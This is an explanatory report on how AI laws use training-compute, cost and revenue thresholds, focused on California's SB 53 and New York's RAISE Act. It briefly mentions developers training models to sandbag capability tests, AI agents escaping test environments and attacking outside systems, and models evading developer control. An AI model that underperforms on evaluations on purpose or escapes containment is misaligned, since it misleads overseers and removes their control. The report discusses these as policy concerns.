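# Compute, Cost and Revenue Thresholds for Frontier AI Obligations: Whom They Misclassify and Whether Combining Them Helps

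## What are compute, cost and revenue thresholds for AI developers meant to do?

Compute, cost and revenue thresholds are numbers in law that determine which developers of artificial intelligence have special safety and transparency duties. A developer above the threshold may have to notify a regulator of a new model, test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents, while one below it has far fewer duties or none. California and the European Union already apply such thresholds, and New York will begin on 1 January 2027. All three target the small group of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then write software, answer scientific questions or draft a contract. Lawmakers worry that the same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon.

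Many other people train AI models too. A university group might train one to sort photographs of beetles, and a start-up might train one to transcribe phone calls. If each of them had to file a safety plan, most of the filings would concern models that could never cause a catastrophe, and the regulator's staff would spend their time reading those filings. So a law of this kind needs a trigger, a fact about the model or the developer that determines whether the duties apply.

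Ideally, danger itself would trigger the obligations, but nobody can measure it, so lawmakers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The legal blood alcohol limit for drivers is a proxy for impaired judgement. Police cannot measure impaired judgement at the roadside, but they can test breath or blood in minutes. The limit leaves out some people it was meant to cover, such as those who drive badly after a single glass (under-inclusion), and covers some it was not meant to cover, such as those who drive steadily just above it (over-inclusion). Lowering the limit reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion, so the legislature would need a better proxy to reduce both at once.

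### Three things to count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law, would take 20,000 such chips about half a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

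Training cost is the monetary value of that compute. Heim and Koessler estimate it at roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Their estimates assume a rental price that they call optimistic, and exclude staff and every run except the final large one. At any given time, therefore, cost and compute rank models in nearly the same order. The two rankings diverge over the years because the compute that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so a fixed dollar figure corresponds to more and more operations.

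A revenue threshold is meant to spare small firms and place the heavier duties on developers who can afford lawyers and testing teams. A compute threshold already does this to some extent, since only well-funded organisations can pay for the largest training runs. A revenue threshold does it explicitly, but it ignores what a low-revenue developer might have built, because revenue describes the company and not, directly, any of its models.

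### A filter, or a verdict

Much of the disagreement over compute thresholds comes from confusing two uses. A threshold can act as a first filter, identifying the models a regulator should examine. It can also determine which safeguards a developer must adopt, such as holding back a release or building a way to shut the model off. Wrongly including a harmless model causes unnecessary paperwork if the threshold is only a filter, but it can put heavy and pointless restrictions on a useful product if the threshold also determines safeguards.

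Heim and Koessler conclude from this that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and more provisional the duty attached to it should be. They find the same pattern in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in depth only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the Union to select the online platforms that must assess the risks they create, although crossing it does not itself make a platform dangerous.

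### Why compute became the filter

The case for compute rests on a scaling law, an observed relationship between a language model's training compute and its prediction errors. During the first long stage of training, called pre-training, a model is trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers score its errors on text it has not seen and call the score the test loss. When they train models of many sizes and plot loss against compute, the points fall close to a smooth curve of the form L = E + a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, a and b are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part of the loss, L − E, by the same proportion. A developer can therefore forecast a model's loss before paying to train it, and a regulator has some reason to expect that the largest run of the year will produce one of the year's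 most capable models. The pattern is empirical, though, and no theory guarantees that it will continue.

Heim and Koessler argue that lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and that more capable models can do more damage when they are misused or fail. They add that compute is easy to count, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from records of chip use. A developer knows the figure before release and can estimate it before training starts, because runs that cost millions of dollars are planned in advance. An early estimate is useful because some duties, such as protecting the model against theft, have to begin during training. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer bought without seeing the customer's code or data.

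Heim and Koessler add that compute thresholds are hard to game. With methods held fixed, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold ends up with a weaker model. Capability tests are easier to game, because a company could choose favorable evaluations or train the model to score badly on purpose (sandbagging). Heim and Koessler admit that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, but they class this as natural progress rather than evasion. That distinction is fair to developers but does little to help regulators, who miss the same capable model either way.

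Heim and Koessler's comparison of eleven possible metrics favours training compute mainly because it is easy to administer. Compute is the only metric they grade "high" for ease of measurement, resistance to circumvention, outside verification and correlation with cost. They grade its correlation with risk only "medium". Direct estimates of risk get "high" for that correlation but "low" for ease of measurement. Heim and Koessler call the ranking a first pass, and the grades are their own judgement.

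Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each step loses information. If each of the three correlations were 0.8 and their errors were independent, for example, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears suddenly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and governments can withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and advise against using it alone to determine which safeguards a developer must ultimately adopt. They accept precautionary measures above the threshold as long as the developer can drop them once tests show the model to be safe.

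Deciding where to set the threshold is a separate difficulty, and in mid-2024 they described three options. A threshold above the largest existing models focuses on the least-understood systems but may miss risky ones already in use. A threshold at the level of the current leading models covers systems that already show some warning signs. An even lower threshold leaves a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. The right choice depends on how risky current models are, which is part of what the reports are supposed to reveal.

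### Hooker's objection

In July 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published the best-known case against these thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She concludes that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Part of her argument is that scaling laws hold for test loss in pre-training, while a regulator needs to know when a model will become able to help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Coding ability has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have changed erratically. Many of the fitted curves are based on fewer than a hundred models. Hooker also writes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

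She also argues that the link is changing. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores for models with 13 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training methods account for much of this. The examples support her general point, but they compare models by size rather than by training compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as many operations as a large one trained on little. The models are also well below the legal thresholds, so they are better evidence of the trend than of how models near 10^26 operations rank.

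Other objections concern how compute is counted. Two models with identical FLOP totals rank as equally risky even if one has had extensive safety training and the other none. Some models consist of several specialised parts, only a few of which are used for any given question, and the rules that Hooker examined did not specify whether every part counts. Developers often continue training a model that somebody else released, which makes the total hard to reconstruct.

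Hooker argues that the blood-alcohol limit works as a fixed threshold because human bodies respond to alcohol in much the same way from year to year. AI methods change from month to month, so a fixed threshold will soon be too high or too low. She recommends a moving threshold that would select the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures, with compute as at most one of them. Governments already use moving thresholds elsewhere. The EU, for example, sets its at-risk-of-poverty line at 60% of median income.

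Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for, though both sides reject compute as the sole measure of risk. Heim and Koessler expect the relation between compute and risk to change slowly enough for regulators to update the threshold, while Hooker does not trust regulators to keep up. They also disagree about timing, where Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument. An index that includes test scores can rank a model only once it exists, and a percentile rule leaves a developer unsure of its status until its rivals have released their models too. The percentile rule would also select about the same share of models every year, however many were dangerous. The dispute over speed depends on evidence about how fast methods improve, and it continues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's conclusion and treats progress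 in algorithms as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

### When the duty is only to register

Another reply is that Hooker's criticism is mostly right but matters less for some kinds of rule. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments gain that understanding through registration and disclosure. If a rough threshold makes the wrong company register, that company does some unnecessary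 paperwork, which they consider a practically negligible burden compared with the risks in question.

This argument is persuasive about over-inclusion as long as the duty stays small, but it does not help with under-inclusion. A register that omits a dangerous model gives the government no information about that model, and may leave it wrongly confident that it has seen everything important. Casper and colleagues also apply the word "process" broadly, to fifteen policy goals that include independent risk assessments and security documentation, which cost much more than a registration form. They answer that the large developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. That answer is fair for the largest companies but weaker for a small developer that a badly placed threshold has included.

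### How the numbers spread

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy in October 2023 through President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Companies planning a model above that level had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. The order thus used compute as a first filter. The threshold was meant for future models, and according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model that large as of July 2024. The order set a second threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as proteins. One existing model used about six times that much compute without clearly posing a new kind of risk, Hooker notes, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. President Trump revoked the order after taking office in January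 2025.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. In mid-2024, a handful of models already exceeded this threshold, probably including GPT-4.

California's legislature then tried to attach safeguards to a threshold with SB 1047, a bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the test was 10^26 operations, the same as the federal figure, and at least $100 million, with a lower figure of $10 million for anyone who modified an existing covered model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the dollar figure would have been the stricter half of the test, equal to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the state had left the dollar figure unchanged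 and chips had kept improving at the same pace, $100 million would have bought nearly 6 × 10^26 operations in a little over four years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers above the threshold would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to turn their models off, and would have faced possible liability for harm.

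Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his message is largely about the threshold. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) framed the key question as whether regulation should be based on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on the system's actual risks. He made both standard objections to a proxy. The first was that the bill was under-inclusive, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and a law aimed at size "could give the public a false sense of security". The second was that it was over-inclusive, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting.

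In the veto message, Newsom named no small model that had shown such danger and offered no other measurable trigger. He asked for rules grounded in "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", though he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Casper and colleagues quote the veto as an example of demanding evidence before passing the kind of law that would produce it. Their criticism only partly fits, because SB 1047 went well beyond disclosure. Newsom's complaint about over-inclusion is strongest against a bill that, like this one, imposed safeguards by size. His worry about false security also applies to a reporting rule. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, dropped the cost test and reserved the heavier duties for developers with large revenues.

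### The position in December 2026

Congress has not overridden these laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The main federal attempts to override those laws so far have been that order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

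The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026. It also covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A summary of a revised version, which one of the sponsors released on 19 November, would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster than Congress. But a Utah bill that combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue failed in the state Senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's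 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

| Law | Test | Effect of meeting the test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a broadly capable base model) with more than 10^26 operations | Developer becomes a "frontier developer" with basic duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | The same, plus gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates | Developer becomes a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties | In force |
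| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may contest | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | California's compute and revenue figures, counting only models already trained | Developer falls into the same two classes as in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

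## How does California's SB 53 use revenue to decide who is covered?

SB 53 uses training compute to decide whether a developer has any duties, and revenue to decide whether a covered developer's duties are light or heavy. A company with $10 billion in sales therefore has no duties under the act unless it has trained a large model, and a developer that has trained one has a short list of duties even if it has no sales.

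### The definitions, in order

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), starts with the "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A program built only to steer cars would fall outside the act, however much compute its developer used.

A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting both types prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by training in a different number format. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and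 the model becomes a frontier model.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started a training run intended to pass the compute threshold. Duties can therefore begin before the model exists. They also have no obvious end, because the definition covers anyone who has ever trained a frontier model.

The definition is less clear about companies that modify other people's models. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it lightly probably stays outside, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked for clearer wording on whether the original developer might be responsible for changes made by others. Their letter appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025),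 the September analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 53 uses revenue to define a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory inside a conglomerate therefore counts the whole group's revenue, but an independent laboratory does not count the revenue of a minority investor. Revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI or from California. Because the definition uses gross revenue, a company that loses money every year can still meet the threshold.

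The act does not define "gross revenues", which could matter for a developer near the threshold. If a customer pays $100 for access to a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the developer's revenue might be $100 or $80, depending on the accounting treatment.

### What each tier owes

| Subject | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
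| Report on releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
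| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, and none about compliance with its own safety plan |
| Safety plan ("frontier AI framework") | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Risk from the developer's own internal use of its models | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
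| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts; notice of rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty in the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. In its framework, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause such an incident, what it does in response and how it protects the model from theft, but the state doesn't set a standard for any of these.

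The revenue test therefore exempts smaller frontier developers from the most informative part of the regime. They must publish the languages their models support, but they need not disclose whether anyone tested the models for knowledge of pathogens.

Falling below the revenue threshold also frees a frontier developer from most of the enforcement. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that misses the 15-day reporting deadline breaks the law but can't be fined under the act. Other state law might provide a remedy, and employees of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation. Incident reports from smaller developers will probably be rare anyway, because most of the listed incidents involve actual death or injury. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) describes this as a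 high bar for reporting.

### From $100 million to $500 million

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 had no revenue test. Anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" and was subject to all of the bill's duties. A draft finding justified using compute alone on the grounds that the threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The enacted law omits that finding.

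The revenue test came from a hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 16 July. The committee's analysis for that hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), cited the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert panel that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The panel had concluded that compute thresholds may work best as a first filter. In response, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, agreed to also require annual gross revenue above $100 million, so that the duties would not burden smaller start-ups. The AI developer Anthropic had used the same figure nine days earlier in its own transparency proposal.

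The panel's report gives this change weak support. The committee was responding to the panel's doubts about compute, but it added a kind of measure that the panel had also advised against. In a passage quoted in the trade associations' letter, the panel called general developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". It argued that small organisations can build influential and risky models, while company-wide figures may bring in large companies from other industries that are only exploring AI.

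On 5 September, Wiener amended the bill again to meet objections from its opponents. He raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and created the lower tier. Under the July amendments, a company with $300 million in revenue would have had to meet every duty, and one with $50 million would have had none. Now both had to meet only the basic duties. The committee gave no calculation for either revenue threshold. The September amendments also removed independent audits that were to begin in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

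The September amendments also made the threshold harder to change. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, starting by 2027 and then yearly, but could not have added poorly resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, without new legislation. If such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to report promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to manage it. The amendments removed both the power to redefine the term and the duty to report. The final act keeps only a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

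### The yearly review

The act replaces the Attorney General's power with an advisory role for the California Department of Technology. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the department must advise the Legislature on whether and how to change the act's three "frontier" definitions, but it cannot change the figures itself. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, treats the review as protection against scope creep, since more developers will pass a fixed compute threshold as computing improves.

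The department must consider whether a developer can learn its status before training or releasing a model, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and follow a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes. A revenue test is simple, but outsiders cannot always verify the result, because listed companies publish audited accounts and private ones usually do not. It also gives developers only partial advance notice. A developer starting a long training run in October knows its tier for the rest of the year but may not know it for the following spring.

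The committee expected the department to be free to recommend criteria other than compute and revenue, including the capabilities of models. But the mandate tells the department to define large frontier developers so that the term covers "well-resourced" ones, which makes the heavier tier depend on a developer's resources. A poorly funded developer that had built something dangerous would not fit that definition, and nobody now has the Attorney General's former duty to report such a finding.

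The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026 but offered no draft recommendation. California Agency Reports, the state's register of agency reports, still listed no filing in August under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### What revenue measures

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply. If, for illustration, preparing and following a safety framework costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold but 12.5% for a company with $40 million in sales. Revenue also gives a rough idea of how many people use a company's model, because paying customers bring in revenue, but it doesn't count people who use models that developers give away.

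Revenue is a much weaker guide to hazard. If two companies train identical models and only one has started selling, a thief who steals either model gets the same capabilities. The trade associations made a similar point in their letter, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small organisation with a highly capable model. But they overstated the gap in SB 53 by describing the amended bill as if developers with revenue below $500 million had no duties. They also represent established technology companies, which had an interest in smaller rivals carrying the same burden.

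The strongest objection to the revenue test is that a developer can have plenty of money but little revenue. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors and released no product counts as small under the test. Yet a company that can pay for a run of 10^26 operations, about $70 million at mid-2024 prices, can usually pay for a safety plan too. So the test mainly spares well-funded companies that have not yet sold much.

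That objection will weaken if computing keeps getting cheaper. If the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the $70 million run would cost about $17.5 million in late 2028 and less than $5 million by the end of 2032. University groups and small firms might then pass 10^26 operations, and a means test would protect those with little money. Revenue would still be an imperfect measure of means, since it leaves out investors' money.

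The opposite complaint, that revenue counts unrelated business, is weaker in California. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales is unaffected unless it, or a company it controls, trains a frontier model. If that happens, the chain's grocery income is not a measure of the model's danger, but it does show that the group can pay for compliance. The panel's warning about large companies that are only exploring AI applies better to a law that tests only revenue.

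Supporters answer that some line is necessary and that this one is easy to understand. In a letter of support reproduced by the committee, Anthropic argued that the bill rightly exempts smaller companies, which are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The point about powerful models supports having a compute threshold, but it is a poor reason for the revenue threshold, because the $500 million line only divides developers that have trained, or are training, a model above 10^26 operations.

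The argument about burdens is better. A new company can look up last year's revenue without hiring a laboratory to test its model or arguing with a regulator about the results. It can also tell investors that the heavier duties won't apply until it has a substantial business. An entrant competing with companies hundreds of times larger may need its first employees to build a product rather than prepare quarterly summaries for the state. This argument is weaker if the duties cost little, because a well-funded entrant then gains less from the exemption. Most of them are disclosure duties that many frontier developers already carried out voluntarily, according to Anthropic's letter.

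### The calendar-year lag

Because the act uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company's tier can lag many months behind its current revenue. For example, an invented company called Larkspur has $40 million in revenue in 2026. It trains a foundation model with 2 × 10^26 operations in March 2027 and releases it in April. Sales grow quickly, and Larkspur's revenue for 2027 reaches $900 million.

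Larkspur becomes a frontier developer when the March training run begins. It stays in the lower tier for the rest of 2027 because its tier depends on the previous year's revenue, which was $40 million. It publishes the basic report in April and needs no safety framework. On 1 January 2028, the relevant figure becomes its 2027 revenue of $900 million, and Larkspur becomes a large frontier developer. By then, customers have been using the model for about nine months.

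Some of the missing information may never be published. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Larkspur was in the lower tier when it released its model, so on a plain reading it does not have to publish a summary for that release, even in 2028, unless it substantially modifies the model. Its new framework must still cover the model, and it must start sending summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use to the state.

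A rolling twelve-month test would reduce the delay. If Larkspur earned its $900 million evenly from April to December, at $100 million a month, it would pass $500 million around the end of August, about four months sooner than under the calendar-year test. A rolling test would be less predictable, though, because a company's tier could change in any month.

Supporters can reasonably describe the existing delay as time to prepare, since Larkspur's managers would see by early autumn that the heavier duties were coming and would have until January to write a framework. This defence is weak for Larkspur, however, because its first frontier model goes from release to mass use during the delay. It best suits a company growing steadily with a model that has been on the market for years.

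The same rule can also produce odd results when revenue falls or ownership changes. If Larkspur's revenue fell to $300 million in 2028, it would return to the lower tier in January 2029 and could stop maintaining its framework, even if millions of people still used the model. If a corporation with $2 billion in 2026 revenue bought Larkspur in June 2027, the buyer would become an affiliate, and Larkspur would probably become a large developer immediately, even though its model and staff had not changed.

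### Audits at the same threshold

These errors are tolerable while the law mainly requires companies to publish a document. They matter more if lawmakers use the same threshold to impose costlier duties. New York has adopted California's revenue test, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Illinois also has a law similar to SB 53. The Illinois law, SB 315 of July 2026, reportedly requires yearly independent audits from 2028 and uses a $500 million threshold.

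When an audit is required, a misplaced threshold makes a company just above it pay outsiders to inspect its work every year. If a risky developer falls just below the threshold, the public gets neither an independent check nor the developer's own account of its safety measures.

California may move in the same direction. Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026, after AI agents repeatedly escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. The questions under study included whether large frontier developers should have independent auditors on site, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom released the resulting expert recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they include mandatory independent testing and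 state power to order an emergency shutdown. They would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

The recommendations that CalMatters lists do not change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds. It is also unclear which tier would have to undergo the testing. The governor's announcement, published by Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies", which could make the revenue threshold less important. If legislators instead add audits to the existing obligations for large frontier developers, a company like Larkspur would go without an audit for its model's first nine months on the market.

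## How did New York's RAISE Act use training cost, and would research spending work better?

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) with a test that combined 10^26 training operations with $100 million in compute cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer will have to file anything under the cost test. Anyone drafting a new cost test would still face the same questions as New York's drafters, starting with which computing to count and at what price.

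### The June 2025 text

The passed text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" in two ways. The first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the larger model met the first test and the smaller model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

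Only a "large developer" had duties, meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that had trained a 10^26 model always met the second condition, because one such model already cost more than $100 million. The second condition therefore excluded only companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a model from a larger one would have had a frontier model but no duties, and it would have needed 17 such models to pass $100 million. The distillation clause had more effect on the large laboratories, because it extended their duties to any smaller model that they distilled from a larger one for more than $5 million.

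The law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes the original test differently, as requiring at least $5 million for one frontier model as well as the $100 million total. That wording comes from an earlier print of the bill, which the New York State Senate also publishes. There, a distilled model counted as a frontier model whatever it cost, and the $5 million minimum was part of the definition of a large developer. Before passage, the drafters moved the $5 million into the definition of a distilled frontier model. They also dropped a requirement that companies planning their first qualifying run write a safety protocol before training began.

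Developers that met the test had heavy duties. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, put safeguards in place and keep records of its model tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or crimes. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Heim and Koessler's principle that cruder proxies should carry lighter duties counts against this design, although the ban depended on risk, and the threshold only determined which companies had to assess that risk.

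### Putting a price on compute

The bill defined compute cost as the cost of the compute used in a model's final training run, at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. The developer calculated this cost itself, and its calculation had to be reasonable.

This definition replaced the developer's actual bill with a standard price. Suppose a final run takes 75 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) and the average published price is $2 per chip-hour. The run's legal cost is $150 million, even if the developer pays only $90 million under a long contract at $1.20 per chip-hour. The figure is the same for a company that owns its chips or trains abroad with cheap electricity. A developer therefore could not reduce its legal cost by finding a discount, and an outsider who knew the chip-hours could check the result. Because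 the price was fixed on the first day of training, a developer also could not drop below the threshold when prices fell during a run.

The drafters also did not specify which cloud prices belonged in the average, although cloud companies publish different prices for different chips and contract lengths. They did not define "final training run" either. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists counting problems that a cost test would share with a compute test, such as whether to count the wasted work when a run fails and restarts from a saved checkpoint, and whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data.

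*What Counts as an AI Startup*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), warns that companies might outsource their training costs to stay below a threshold. New York's drafters had partly anticipated this. Their definition of a "person" included groups acting in concert, and a buyer that acquired all the rights in a frontier model became the large developer in the seller's place. A contractor that trained a model and kept some of the rights remained responsible.

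### What 10^26 operations cost

A run's cost depends on the number of operations, the useful operations that each chip performs per second, and the hourly price of a chip. Assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is what a chip rated at 10^15 delivers when it works at 40% of its rated speed. Then:

chip-hours = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million and meets both parts of New York's original test. Below about $1.44 an hour, the same run costs less than $100 million and does not meet the test, although the model and its dangers are the same.

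A cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations works out to $1 per 10^18 operations. As long as 10^18 useful operations cost more than $1, any run above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the cost requirement has no effect. Once they cost less than $1, the cost requirement becomes the stricter one, and the effective threshold is the number of operations $100 million buys.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Stricter half of the test |
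|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 | Compute |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | Compute |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | Equal |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | Cost |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | Cost |

In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, at a rental price they called optimistic. On that estimate, the cost half of the test was already the stricter one when the legislature voted, but at $2 an hour it was not. Both prices are defensible, so which half mattered in 2025 depends on the price used.

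The compute needed to reach the $100 million threshold also rises as compute gets cheaper, even if nobody amends the law. If the compute that a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the $139 million run will cost $100 million after about a year. After another 2.1 years, $100 million will buy 2 × 10^26 operations, and 2.1 years later, 4 × 10^26. Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. A chip that does twice the useful work and rents for $2.80 an hour completes 10^26 operations for about $97 million.

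Engineering skill also affects training cost. Suppose two developers each train a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations when chips rent for $1.20 an hour. One gets 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip and spends about $83 million. The other has less efficient software, gets 2.5 × 10^14 and spends about $133 million. Only the second would have fallen under New York's test, though the first developer's more skilled engineers may well have built the better model.

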